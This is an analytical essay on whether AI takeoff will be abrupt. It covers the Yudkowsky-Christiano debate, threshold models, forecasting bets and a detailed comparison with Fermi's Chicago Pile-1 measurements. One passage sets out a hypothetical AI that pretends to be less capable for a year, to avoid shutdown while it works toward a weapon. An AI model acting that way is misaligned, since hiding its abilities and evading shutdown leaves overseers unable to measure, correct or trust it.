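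Developers may get more warning about a new design than outsiders do. They normally try a small version first, and if its results improved steeply with size, they would have reason to expect more from a larger one. Outsiders might know nothing until the large version was running. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive project could well be outside the places where most of the money goes, as the Wright brothers' workshop was outside most spending on transport. He also cited AlphaGo, a small team's success while the world was investing billions in better software. In the discussion recorded as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had joined, Christiano replied that sudden progress at Go was possible because people had invested so little in it. He accepts that a new design can overtake an old one by improving faster, but he bets that people will notice it while it is still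 slightly worse.

### A missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares consider long-term memory and the ability to keep learning only two of the possible missing pieces. In the 2025 supplement they write that, for all anyone knows, any of a dozen factors could be the last piece, or it could be something nobody has thought of. They also caution against using human history to identify the thresholds for AI. Language and science may have transformed human life, but AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start, so neither is necessarily a threshold for them.

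In a simple model, an AI can get steadily better at most steps of research and still complete no projects because it lacks one ability. Suppose a research project has ten steps and succeeds only if all ten go right. An AI that gets each step right half the time completes about one project in 1,000. At 80% per step it completes about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. Now suppose the AI does nine steps at 95% but cannot do the tenth at all, because that step needs memory. It completes nothing, however good it becomes at the other nine. If developers then add memory and the AI does the tenth step at 95% too, its success rate jumps from zero to about 60%.

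Ngo gave a reason to expect less of a jump than this. People fill in whatever AI cannot do, so a person could already be doing the tenth step, and the pair would complete about 63% of projects if the person never made a mistake. Adding memory would remove the person's wages and delays, which could greatly speed up the work, but the work would already be getting done. Ngo thought that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because no other species was there to fill the gap. Yudkowsky partly agreed, since he uses the same reasoning to explain why AI will not change the economy much until it can bypass people. But he thought that complicated systems usually contain some thresholds, and that the right lesson from human history was to expect "some weird thresholds" in the history of AI too.

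Researchers can get warning of a missing piece only if someone has identified it, because otherwise they cannot test for it. They can test for memory, for example, and watch it improve, though they may not know how much else it would make possible.

### Which thresholds people could see coming

| Threshold | Who names it | Sign that AI has crossed it | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement that sustains itself (k above 1) | Yudkowsky; Yudkowsky and Christiano | Progress speeds up or continues without more human effort | Possible, if somebody estimates k |
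| Automation of AI research | Hastings-Woodhouse | AI improves AI better than top engineers do | Good: tests and work records show AI's growing share |
| Core of generality | Yudkowsky and Christiano; Ngo and Yudkowsky; Soares | AI invents new things in fields far from its training | Poor: existing curves may not jump |
| Design that keeps improving with compute | Yudkowsky and Christiano | Broad ability keeps rising as developers add chips | Some for the developers, perhaps none for outsiders |
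| Missing piece, such as memory | If Anyone Builds It | Many abilities jump after one addition | Some if people know the piece, none if they don't |

The threshold argument is strongest if the threshold is the core of generality or an unidentified missing piece, since an ability that AI lacks may not show up in a growth curve. It is weakest for the automation of research, which is a matter of degree that people can track as it happens. Self-improvement falls between these two cases, because k exists before the threshold but is hard to estimate.

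Fermi's pile illustrates runaway feedback, one of the thresholds whose approach can be measured. The claim that nobody can see the threshold coming fits the comparison between apes and humans better. A proponent who combines the two comparisons to argue for runaway feedback that nobody can see coming has to show that a single threshold has both features.

A proponent can reply that being measurable in principle is of little use if nobody agrees on what to measure. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano proposed the falling amount of computing power needed for a fixed task. Yudkowsky said this would be good to know but was not obviously relevant to anything important. The objection has some force, because a fall in the computing power needed for today's tasks may be a poor guide to future abilities. But it is an objection to current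 measures, and better ones could answer it.

### Whether any record could count against the argument

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", so he could not tell what it ruled out. Much in the 2021 debate supports him. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming model, either stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. He also said he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a pretty big deal ten years later but still not generally intelligent.

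Yudkowsky did commit himself on spending. Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected trillions before the end, along with revenues in the trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning that much. About an hour later he wrote that there might well be a trillion dollars in what looked like AI research, with the decisive system still an odd prototype off to one side. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a projection that US spending on AI would pass a quarter of a trillion dollars in 2025. That figure covers more than research, and spending has kept growing since, so it is moving toward Christiano's forecast. But under Yudkowsky's second statement, even spending in the trillions would not count against a threshold.

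An open list of thresholds makes this problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are twelve candidates and that each has an independent 5% chance of setting off an abrupt takeoff. The chance that at least one does is about 46%, and it falls to about 26% if AI passes six of them smoothly. Somebody with a fixed list should therefore lower their estimate a little with each candidate that AI passes smoothly. Somebody who can always add another candidate, or who defines the threshold as whatever sets off the takeoff, never has to.

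Proponents can honestly be uncertain about where a threshold lies, but a view compatible with any record of progress gains no support from that record. Christiano was willing to accept that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky might not produce different predictions in advance. In that case, he thought, Yudkowsky should not claim credit for predicting events well or fault others for predicting them badly.

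Yudkowsky had set a similar standard himself. In the 2013 paper, he wanted each side to state which assumptions it thought history had already ruled out. He also worried about the related argument that a superhuman mind would find sources of power nobody can foresee. He wrote that an argument that is impossible to defeat is "insensitive to reality", and he was not sure how people could find out that no such sources existed, if that were true.

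Some of his statements do rule things out. His 2021 remark about the end of the world, which he hedged, would be wrong if AI did all AI research for several years while people watched and measured the results. He also told Ngo that it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time alongside AI systems that converse like people and have the ambition to run their own companies but are not much good at science. A proponent could go further and commit to one threshold at a time. Somebody who chose self-improvement would then have to become less confident if AI did a growing share of AI research for years and estimates of k stayed well below 1. Somebody who chose the core of generality could name in advance an invention that counts and say how soon after it the takeoff should come.

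## The case that the approach to the threshold will be visible

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) observes that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself, and that people have a financial reason to build the worse version first. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. This argument for expecting a warning does not depend on knowing which threshold matters or where it lies.

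Christiano's point that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement follows from this, and in the 2021 debate he restated it in terms of speed. If some prototype could take off in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could have taken off in a month, and it would have taken off first. The same reasoning applies to the month-long system and to each one before it, until we reach an AI that improves itself no faster than human researchers improve it. Christiano expects the handover from human researchers to AI to happen there. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, and not when doubling took a year. He pointed out that culture overtook biological evolution as the main source of change in human life once it was about as fast as evolution.

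### A worked example of the crossover point

The crossover point is when AI contributes as much to AI progress as human researchers do. Christiano described the total as x + y, with the AI contribution y growing faster than the human contribution x. Suppose human researchers contribute a constant 1 unit of progress a year, while AI starts at 1/8 of a unit a year and its contribution doubles every year. AI reaches the crossover point after three years, when total progress is 2 units a year.

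This version leaves out feedback, because AI's contribution doubles once a year however fast research is going. To put feedback in, let AI's contribution y grow at a rate proportional to the total speed, starting from the same doubling time of one year:

dy/dt = (ln 2 / 1.125) × y × (1 + y).

The table gives the year in which AI reaches each level in both versions.

| AI's contribution | Total speed | AI's share | Year reached, no feedback | Year reached, with feedback |
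|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.125 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 20% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 33% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 (crossover) | 2 | 50% | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 9 | 89% | 6 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 17 | 94% | 7 | 3.5 |

Without feedback, the total speed takes about 1.6 years to double after the crossover, and later doublings get closer to one year each. With feedback, AI's contribution is doubling about every seven months at the crossover, and the formula gives an infinite speed a little over a year later. Real research would hit limits, such as the supply of chips, well before that point. Either way, the speedup at the crossover takes months or years rather than seconds, and by then AI has been doing a substantial and growing share of the work for two years or more.

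The version with feedback also bears on Yudkowsky's remark about multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. In this example, AI's loop can sustain itself from the first row. If every human researcher stopped working in year 0, AI would still improve itself and reach the same runaway, but in about 13 years instead of 3.6. Passing criticality can therefore be uneventful, since the loop may be so slow at that stage that people are still doing nearly all the work.

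The example partly supports the other side. The two versions complete their first doubling only about two and a half weeks apart, yet one reaches a speed of 17 in year 7 and the other halfway through year 3. Anyone who extrapolated from the first year alone would miss this difference. But an observer who kept watching would see the second and third doublings arrive early, and would have well over a year to draw conclusions before the speed went off the scale.

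Whether the approach is visible also depends on what the observer measures. During the first year, AI's contribution doubles while the total speed rises by only 11%. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues similarly that AI could advance steadily and still have no major effect on world output until it was about to transform it. Such a takeoff might fail Christiano's own test, the four-year doubling of world output, even though AI itself never made a jump. People who measure AI's share of the work separately would get warning of the approach.

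Astral Codex Ten suggests one possible such measurement, the hours of human labour needed for each breakthrough. This number falls as AI improves, and it will pass through something like 0.001 before reaching zero, so removing the last human should not make much difference. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this poorly describes how horses disappeared from transport or how people dropped out of top-level Go. But the hours would still have to fall a long way, and a laboratory could track them.

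The weakest part of the example is that it adds human and AI work together as if they were interchangeable, so that a small amount of AI work produces a small amount of progress. If AI lacked some essential piece, its contribution could stay at zero for years and then jump to well above 1. The table can't rule that out, and the only argument against it is Christiano's broader claim that somebody will have built a worse version of the missing piece first.

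### Both views end in very fast growth

Christiano does not expect AI progress to be slow in the ordinary sense. His blog post *Hyperbolic growth* gives an illustrative sequence in which world output doubles over the 20 years to 2025, then over 10 years, 5 years, 2 years, 1 year and half a year. Growth would go from its familiar pace to a doubling every six months in less than two decades. He had little idea whether the acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In the 2021 debate he described AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, perhaps doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that.

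The dispute is mostly about how much people will see beforehand. Christiano warned that even on his own view, the eventful part would last only a few years, and the world would change so quickly that people could easily fail to respond unless they had prepared.

Hanson, who expected AI to arrive as gradually as farming and industry had, also expected the approach to the threshold to be visible. He thought that human-level AI would probably begin with "uploads", computer copies of particular human brains. Astral Codex Ten judges that this has made his position less relevant, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky went further in 2021, claiming that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's expectation that AI would progress field by field, with no program far ahead of its rivals. Christiano also disagreed with many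 of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as those about intelligence being messy and having many parts, and said they distracted from the stronger argument about slightly worse versions. The crossover argument requires only that AI's contribution to research grows by steps, so it would hold even if intelligence turned out to be quite simple.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky thought mediocre self-improvement might come only five days before great self-improvement. AI would then have to go from contributing very little to contributing far more than people do, with almost no time in between. Astral Codex Ten finds this hard to believe. Codex, which OpenAI released in 2021, probably made AI research a little easier, and superintelligence was not a few days away. Yudkowsky would have to suppose that a tool helps a little, better technology then adds no further help for a long time, and superintelligence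 follows. He might reply that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. But interns in some laboratories do much of the work and still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so intermediate levels of ability exist at least among people.

The same post describes a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. Someone who claims that a huge cliff lies just out of view needs more evidence than someone who expects the slope to continue, even if there have been three smaller cliffs along the way. This is a fair way to assign the burden of proof if the ground ahead is like the ground already crossed. Proponents of the threshold argument deny that it is, so the image will not persuade them. The point about interns is better evidence because it concerns how research is divided up.

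Yudkowsky also questioned whether "AI makes research twice as fast" had a definite meaning. He asked whether it would count if an old-fashioned program laid out a new chip that let researchers write in one month a paper that would have taken two. He also asked whether journal editors would block the takeoff if they stayed as slow as ever. Christiano answered that he meant the field's overall output, including the effect of any bottlenecks in practice. If human gatekeepers always held that output back, the doubling would never come and he would have been wrong.

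Christiano then conceded that an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing. In the example above, if nobody let AI do research until it could contribute 8 units, total speed would go from 1 to 9 as soon as they did. The crossover argument therefore relies on companies using each model for research roughly as soon as it is any good at it. Competition pushes them to do so, but a law or safety rule that kept AI out of research for some years and then lapsed could produce the jump he otherwise doubts.

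Yudkowsky saw nothing surprising in a powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate research, because earlier versions were no good for it or large companies had not adopted them. He compared it to an AI system that fails until its builders learn one particular training trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but doubted that it happens to the leading ones, whose builders have already found the easy gains. In a later comment, Yudkowsky said he thought this assumed there would be no "secrets" in AI, using the investor Peter Thiel's word for things that people could know but hardly anybody does. On Christiano's view, nobody could spend $1 billion on the path to superintelligence before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this described chip manufacturing, where many firms compete for small improvements, better than it described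 most great moments in technology. He allowed that AI might turn out to follow a well-travelled path.

Christiano also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Since 2021, many companies have invested heavily in language models, which makes a sudden lead by one obscure team less likely if superintelligence comes from those models. If it comes from a different kind of AI, as Byrnes expects, that investment is little evidence about how it will arrive.

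The most troublesome reply for anyone who hopes to measure the approach is that an AI could hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. It wants to build a weapon that requires an IQ of 800, and it expects people to switch it off if they find out. Its best plan is to spend a year pretending to be less able than it is. Its ability rises smoothly throughout, but people measuring it see a lull and then a catastrophe.

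Supporters of the continuity view can answer that hiding is also a skill, and that clumsy attempts should come before successful ones. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He expected an earlier, weaker AI that half understood its situation and avoided some of the things its operators would object to. In his main scenario, the operators are pleased with its behaviour. In a better one, they recognise the danger and stop, but they cannot fix the problem and somebody else goes ahead. Here he grants that there will be a warning but doubts that people will interpret it correctly or act on it.

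Christiano had written that the world would probably be in uproar by the time very powerful AI appeared. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had their own supplies. The argument over the 2025 book involves a similar disagreement. The reviewer who hoped to learn from earlier systems relied on Christiano's premise that they would closely resemble the dangerous one. The defender, who stressed that an AI's aims can shift, did not need to dispute that premise. If the defender is right, people could see every step coming and still draw the wrong lesson from the last safe system. That would be a serious problem for safety, but it is no reason to expect an abrupt takeoff.

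### How the two sides tried to test their views

A smooth trend can hide jumps in ability if the graph measures the wrong thing. In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten post, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett noted that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have worked out from the test score which abilities would appear at which level. A model scoring 0.9 might be largely useless and one scoring 0.8 useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and called it a shell game to show people smooth lines and then tell them to expect smooth abilities.

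Christiano answered that he would predict gradual change in whatever Yudkowsky cared about, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or any benchmark in use. If none of those would do, he asked Yudkowsky to propose something else. This seems a reasonable demand. Gwern's point shows that one particular score is a poor guide to ability, and the remedy is to track abilities directly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky still had difficulty finding a bet, partly because evidence for their positions would appear at different times. Both thought that world output growing by 10% in a year because of AI would favour Christiano, though Yudkowsky said this was compatible with his own model. Nothing comparable could favour Yudkowsky until very late. When Yudkowsky asked what sign of his view people might see before the end, Christiano suggested that AI might run into obstacles on the way to human-level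 performance, or that some ability might jump in an area where people were already investing heavily.

Christiano also worked out how little a few bets would settle. Suppose he gives each of eight surprising events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none happens, the odds move towards Christiano's view by a factor of about 2. If exactly one happens, they move towards Yudkowsky's by a factor of about 1.5. The bets could take years to resolve and leave the two not much closer to agreement.

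### What happened to the Codex predictions

In 2021 Christiano thought Codex was an impressive demonstration but not useful. He expected a series of poor but gradually improving coding assistants to speed up programming very significantly before any takeoff. He suggested that income would rise quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year, then double every year. Yudkowsky, who thought either stagnation or a leap was possible, half-offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted an over-or-under bet instead, because big jumps in value would surprise him, while a product failing to make money would surprise him no more than it would Yudkowsky.

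Christiano's forecast about usefulness has held up well. GitHub Copilot, the first widely sold product built on Codex, went on general sale in 2022 and mostly completed lines and short functions. By 2025 the leading tools could work through a whole project, changing many files, running the tests and correcting their own mistakes. Large numbers of programmers used each generation before the next one arrived.

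His 2021 forecast of income was far too low. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2022 would give $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026. Anthropic said that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, also reported passing $1 billion in late 2025.

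Whether this was a jump depends on what one plots. Claude Code went from nothing to $1 billion in half a year, but Copilot and Cursor were already on the market, and customers could see Claude Code as the next and better coding tool. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for saying that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would look to a lightly regulated business like coding tools or romantic chatbots. But he had also been ready for five years of stagnation, so this result supports his view less than if he had committed to the jump. The outcome counts against Christiano's numbers more than against his general picture, since systems with most of the technology came first and earned money.

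The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad went more clearly Yudkowsky's way. In their exchange, he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, while Christiano began below 4%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Given those forecasts, the result should multiply an onlooker's odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster of AI's speed by about four. It is weaker evidence about thresholds. Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect. He also thought that theorem-proving programs still had easy gains to make because people had invested so little in them, and he predicts fast progress in neglected areas.

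### Whether growing revenue is evidence

In 2023 Christiano tried to use AI's commercial growth to test whether takeoff would be abrupt. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. Proponents of an abrupt takeoff expected less but would not say how much less, so he assigned them a range from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal weight on each of the six tenfold steps. He guessed that such systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which ruled out the lowest two steps. Because the abrupt view had put a third of its weight on those steps and his had put none, the odds should shift toward his view by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion a year the factor would be 3.

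Byrnes objected that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he had not made. He argued that a belief about how suddenly general AI will arrive need not imply anything about how much money other software makes first, just as the law of conservation of energy does not determine how quickly tritium decays and is no worse a law for it. He added that the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and that computers had been taking over its low end since the 1990s, so no sensible person would have expected AI income to stop below $1 billion.

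Byrnes is right about the lower steps. A range that starts at $10 million puts the abrupt view at a disadvantage that few of its proponents would accept, and without that low start the early revenue proves little. His comparison with tritium works less well. As Christiano replied, if other AI systems transform the economy before the kind Byrnes has in mind arrives, the takeoff is not abrupt in the sense at issue. Anyone who predicts an abrupt takeoff is therefore also predicting that other AI will not get that far. Byrnes then suggested that AI short of general intelligence might end up mattering only about as much as the internet, the car or the printing press. Christiano asked why the limit should fall at $1 trillion a year and not at $10 trillion. After thinking about where language models would level off, Byrnes said he expected them mainly to assist skilled people without replacing them.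 He was not very confident in this, but it is a prediction that the next few years of AI research could prove wrong.

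## What Fermi could learn from a pile below criticality

The threshold argument treats Fermi's pile as a case where gradual change below a threshold was a poor guide to what happened above it. This claim is easy to test, because physicists can calculate how a pile behaves on either side of criticality, and Fermi's team recorded measurements as the pile grew.

### Where a sub-critical pile settles

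Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, so a pile always has some neutrons that its chain reaction did not produce. Suppose that s of these appear in every round, and that each neutron already in the pile leads to k new ones. If the pile holds N neutrons in one round, it holds s + kN in the next. The level stops changing when N = s + kN, which gives

N = s/(1 − k).

The number of neutrons in the pile therefore settles at 10 times s when k is 0.9, at 100 times s when k is 0.99 and at 1,000 times s when k is 0.999. When k is 1.001, the number grows without limit. The table shows how the number grows in four piles that start with no neutrons.

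| k | Level after 1,000 rounds | Level after 10,000 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10s | 10s | 10s |
| 0.99 | 100s | 100s | 100s |
| 0.999 | 632s | 1,000s | 1,000s |
| 1.001 | 1,717s | about 22 million s | none |

An observer who saw only the piles below criticality would have two signs that a threshold was near. The settled level rises more and more steeply, doubling each time k covers half of its remaining distance to 1. The pile also takes longer to settle. Starting empty, it comes within 5% of its final level after 29 rounds at k = 0.9, but needs about 300 rounds at 0.99 and about 3,000 at 0.999.

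The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook, explains how reactor operators use the climbing level to make a prediction. The level is awkward to plot because it grows without limit as k approaches 1, so operators plot its inverse, (1 − k)/s, which falls to zero exactly when k reaches 1. In the handbook's example, operators withdraw a control rod two inches at a time, and the count rises from 50 neutrons a second to 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and 500. Dividing 50 by each count gives 1, 0.91, 0.75, 0.58, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.10, and a line through these points reaches zero at about 13 inches. An operator who stopped at eight inches, before the count had tripled, would have made nearly the same prediction. The first two readings alone would have put the critical point at 22 inches, dangerously far out.

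### The measurements, layer by layer

Fermi used a version of this method in Chicago. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how his team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile every night and measured the next morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They added no neutron source because the uranium produced enough neutrons by itself.

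The count would have risen even without much of a chain reaction, because each new layer of uranium brought more of these spontaneous neutrons. To remove this effect, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius (roughly, the radius of a sphere that would behave the same way) by the count at the centre. If an endless pile of the same material had a k of exactly 1, this ratio would have stayed constant as the pile grew. Instead it fell steadily, and he expected the pile to become critical when the ratio reached zero.

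The first three columns below come from Fermi's table. The last column gives the layer at which a straight line through that row's reading and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layer | Count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

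Fermi drew a curve through his points and put the critical layer at about the 56th. Straight-line extrapolations came within seven layers of this when the pile was only half built and the neutron count was less than 2% of what it would be at layer 54. They erred on the safe side, predicting criticality too early. The curve flattened towards the end, probably in part because the team had put its best uranium and graphite in the middle.

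Extrapolating the raw counts would have given a much worse prediction. The count rose 2.8-fold between layers 51 and 54. Another 2.8-fold rise would have brought it to a steady rate of about 35,000 a minute at layer 57, but the entry for that layer in Fermi's table is "divergent".

Before construction began, Fermi's team had already used sub-critical piles to estimate an even more important number, the k of an endless pile. In what they called exponential experiments, they put neutron sources at the bottom of a small pile and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. The higher the material's k, the more slowly the neutrons thin out. From these measurements the team calculated that k would be about 1.04 with uranium oxide and 1.07 with uranium metal, so a large enough pile would become critical. Later calculations from the size of the finished pile showed that these values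 were too low by only 0.003 or 0.004. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a history based on participants' recollections, counts thirty sub-critical piles before the one that worked.

Predictions from theory alone had been less exact. The team had planned a sphere of about 75 layers and surrounded it with a balloon-cloth tent, so that they could pump out the air if the pile still fell short of criticality. Measurements on the half-built pile showed that it would need fewer layers, and the team never used the tent. Fermi knew the form of the curve from the physics and used the sub-critical data to fill in its numbers.

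Fermi's success established a method for predicting criticality from measurements taken below it. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a history of later wartime experiments with uranium-235 and plutonium, credits him with the method and notes that his plot "clearly predicted" the critical layer. Physicists can also use random fluctuations in a pile's neutron counts to estimate how far it is from criticality. Neutrons from one chain arrive in bursts, and the bursts get larger as k approaches 1. *Estimating subcritical multiplication from stochastic neutron noise* (2026) develops such a method and cites work on retrieving damaged nuclear fuel, where nobody knows exactly what the debris contains.

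### The start-up on 2 December 1942

By late November, according to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, it was clear that the pile would become critical when the 56th layer was complete. The team added a 57th during the night of 1 December, while strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, held k below 1. That evening, two of the team leaders, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, took measurements that convinced them the pile would run by itself once the strips came out. They had agreed not to try it without Fermi, so they locked the cadmium in place.

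The next morning Fermi had all the rods removed except one, which the physicist George Weil pulled out in stages. Weil first left 13 feet of it inside. The U.S. Department of Energy's history recounts that Fermi pointed to the spot on the graph of the neutron level where he said the line would level off, and a few minutes later it did. Weil withdrew the rod by another foot, then by smaller amounts, and each time the neutron level rose and settled where Fermi had predicted. At about half past three, Fermi had Weil pull the rod out one more foot and said that this time the line would keep climbing. It did, and he let the pile run for 28 minutes.

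Popular accounts say the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi reported that with all the cadmium out, when k was 1.0006, it doubled roughly every minute and took two minutes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The formula in the U.S. Department of Energy's handbook gives a doubling time of 1.1 to 1.4 minutes at that k, which supports Fermi's figures. The two-minute doubling time may come from confusing the two measures, or the rod may not have been fully out during the first run.

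The total rise is also uncertain. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares multiply out the two-minute doublings to get a 16,000-fold increase. But the pile finished at about half a watt, which by Fermi's conversion corresponds to some 2.2 million counts a minute. A 16,000-fold rise would then have started from about 130 counts a minute, a level the pile had already passed at around its 24th layer, so the real rise was probably much smaller. Either way, the level rose without settling, as Fermi said it would.

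### Delayed neutrons and the extra 0.65%

The reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly above criticality because it still depended on delayed neutrons, the few that decaying fission fragments emit late. They make up 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235, and the fragments' half-lives range from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute. Counting only prompt neutrons, the pile's k was about 0.994. Each delayed neutron started a chain that averaged about 170 prompt neutrons before dying out, so the reaction could grow only as fast as new delayed neutrons appeared.

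If k had exceeded 1 by about 0.65%, the prompt neutrons alone could have sustained the reaction. On Fermi's figures for the pile's size and material, adding roughly six layers beyond the critical one would have raised k that far. A team that built the planned 75-layer sphere without measuring or using cadmium would have passed that point before finishing.

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2013 paper that a pile with a k of 1.0006 for prompt neutrons would double every tenth of a second. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 rounds, so his figure implies that a round lasts a little under a ten-thousandth of a second. In a graphite pile, a neutron usually survives for closer to a thousandth of a second, which would make the doubling time about one second. His figure therefore looks about ten times too short for this pile, though it would suit some other reactors. The difference matters less than it may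 seem, because even at one doubling a second, the neutron level would quadruple in the roughly two seconds Fermi's safety rods took to fall into place.

The neutron level's growth rate changes smoothly as k rises, even near the prompt threshold. According to the handbook, reaching this threshold brings no dramatic change in how neutrons behave. In one of its examples, the neutron level in a reactor with k at 1.0025 doubles about every 13 seconds. Fermi found that with one of his rods one centimetre past the critical position, the neutron level would take about four hours to grow 2.7-fold. So crossing criticality can be almost imperceptible, and how quickly a pile becomes dangerous depends on how far k rises above 1.

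The formula for the settled level, s/(1 − k), includes neither the length of a round nor the share of delayed neutrons. Two piles with the same s and k would settle at the same level, even if one would later double in a minute and the other in a second. The inverse plot therefore predicts where the threshold is but not how fast the reaction will grow beyond it. Fermi knew about delayed neutrons from other experiments, and he could also have seen their effect in how slowly the pile settled after each movement of the rod. But an observer with only the settled levels could have identified the 56th layer as the threshold and still not known whether there would be time to put the rod back. This supports the narrower version of the threshold argument, the claim about speed.

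People who understood the physics could still be surprised. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Castle Bravo bomb test, which had three times the expected yield because one form of lithium that its designers thought was inert also took part in the reaction. They add that Fermi's pile could similarly have had some unknown effect that raised k as the neutron level grew. Sub-critical measurements could not have ruled this out, because they never reached those levels.

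### The jump that the analogy describes

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), written for the research project AI Impacts, distinguishes two nuclear jumps that are easy to confuse. The first was in the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. The second happens within a single pile, which changes from nearly inert to highly reactive as somebody adds material. The analogy with AI concerns this second jump.

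Grace argues that the leap in weapons came mainly from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones, which release energy on a vastly different scale, with nothing in between. She sees no obvious counterpart to this in AI. The need for a critical mass does not explain the leap. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first bomb, so even gradual growth in bomb power over those years would have amounted to about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The rapid arrival of nuclear weapons is therefore no extra evidence that AI will arrive abruptly. The threshold argument has to rest on what happens inside a pile, and Fermi's measurements only partly support it.

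### What a record shows when nobody knows the law

Yudkowsky and Soares regard Fermi's success as a warning because nobody understands AI nearly as well as he understood uranium. But they don't think an observer without the theory would be helpless. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* includes an imagined argument between two such observers. One notices that the bricks give off more power when brought together, infers that the process is self-reinforcing, and points out that mathematical models of such processes tend to explode if pushed far enough. The other replies that every real process reaches a limit. The first answers that the limit may be very high, and that scientists' disagreement about where the threshold lies is a reason to worry more.

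For a pile, the worried observer is right, and neutron counts that rose more steeply with every layer would have been good evidence. But this means the sub-critical record did contain a warning. To reason the same way about AI, an observer would first need to show that AI improvements lead to further improvements in a similar way, and a rising curve is not enough to show that.

A rise in a pile's neutron level does not by itself show how close the pile is to criticality. If the level rises tenfold, the outside source could have grown tenfold while k stayed at 0.9, or the source could have stayed the same while k went from 0.9 to 0.99. If k then rises by 0.011, the level goes up by about 12% in the first case, but in the second k passes 1 and the level never settles. Fermi could tell these cases apart because he had worked out how the source grew with the pile and divided by it. A curve of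 AI's abilities is ambiguous in the same way, because the human work and money behind it have also been growing.

Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that people were unlikely to predict the moment of an intelligence explosion as Fermi had predicted when his pile would go critical. He hoped they could still work out whether AI that improves itself would eventually reach explosive growth at all. Until they can, they may have little to go on except that it has not happened yet. For that situation, he appealed to Laplace's rule of succession. After n new AI designs without an explosion, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next design will produce one, or about 14% after five designs and 8% after ten.

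Laplace's rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, so each failure makes success on the next trial look less likely. This need not hold for a threshold at a fixed point. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold lies in the next ten equal steps of progress, with each step equally likely, and a 50% chance that there is none. Each of the first nine uneventful steps lowers the probability that a threshold exists but raises the probability of meeting it on the next step.

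| Uneventful steps so far | Belief that a threshold lies ahead | Chance that the next step crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

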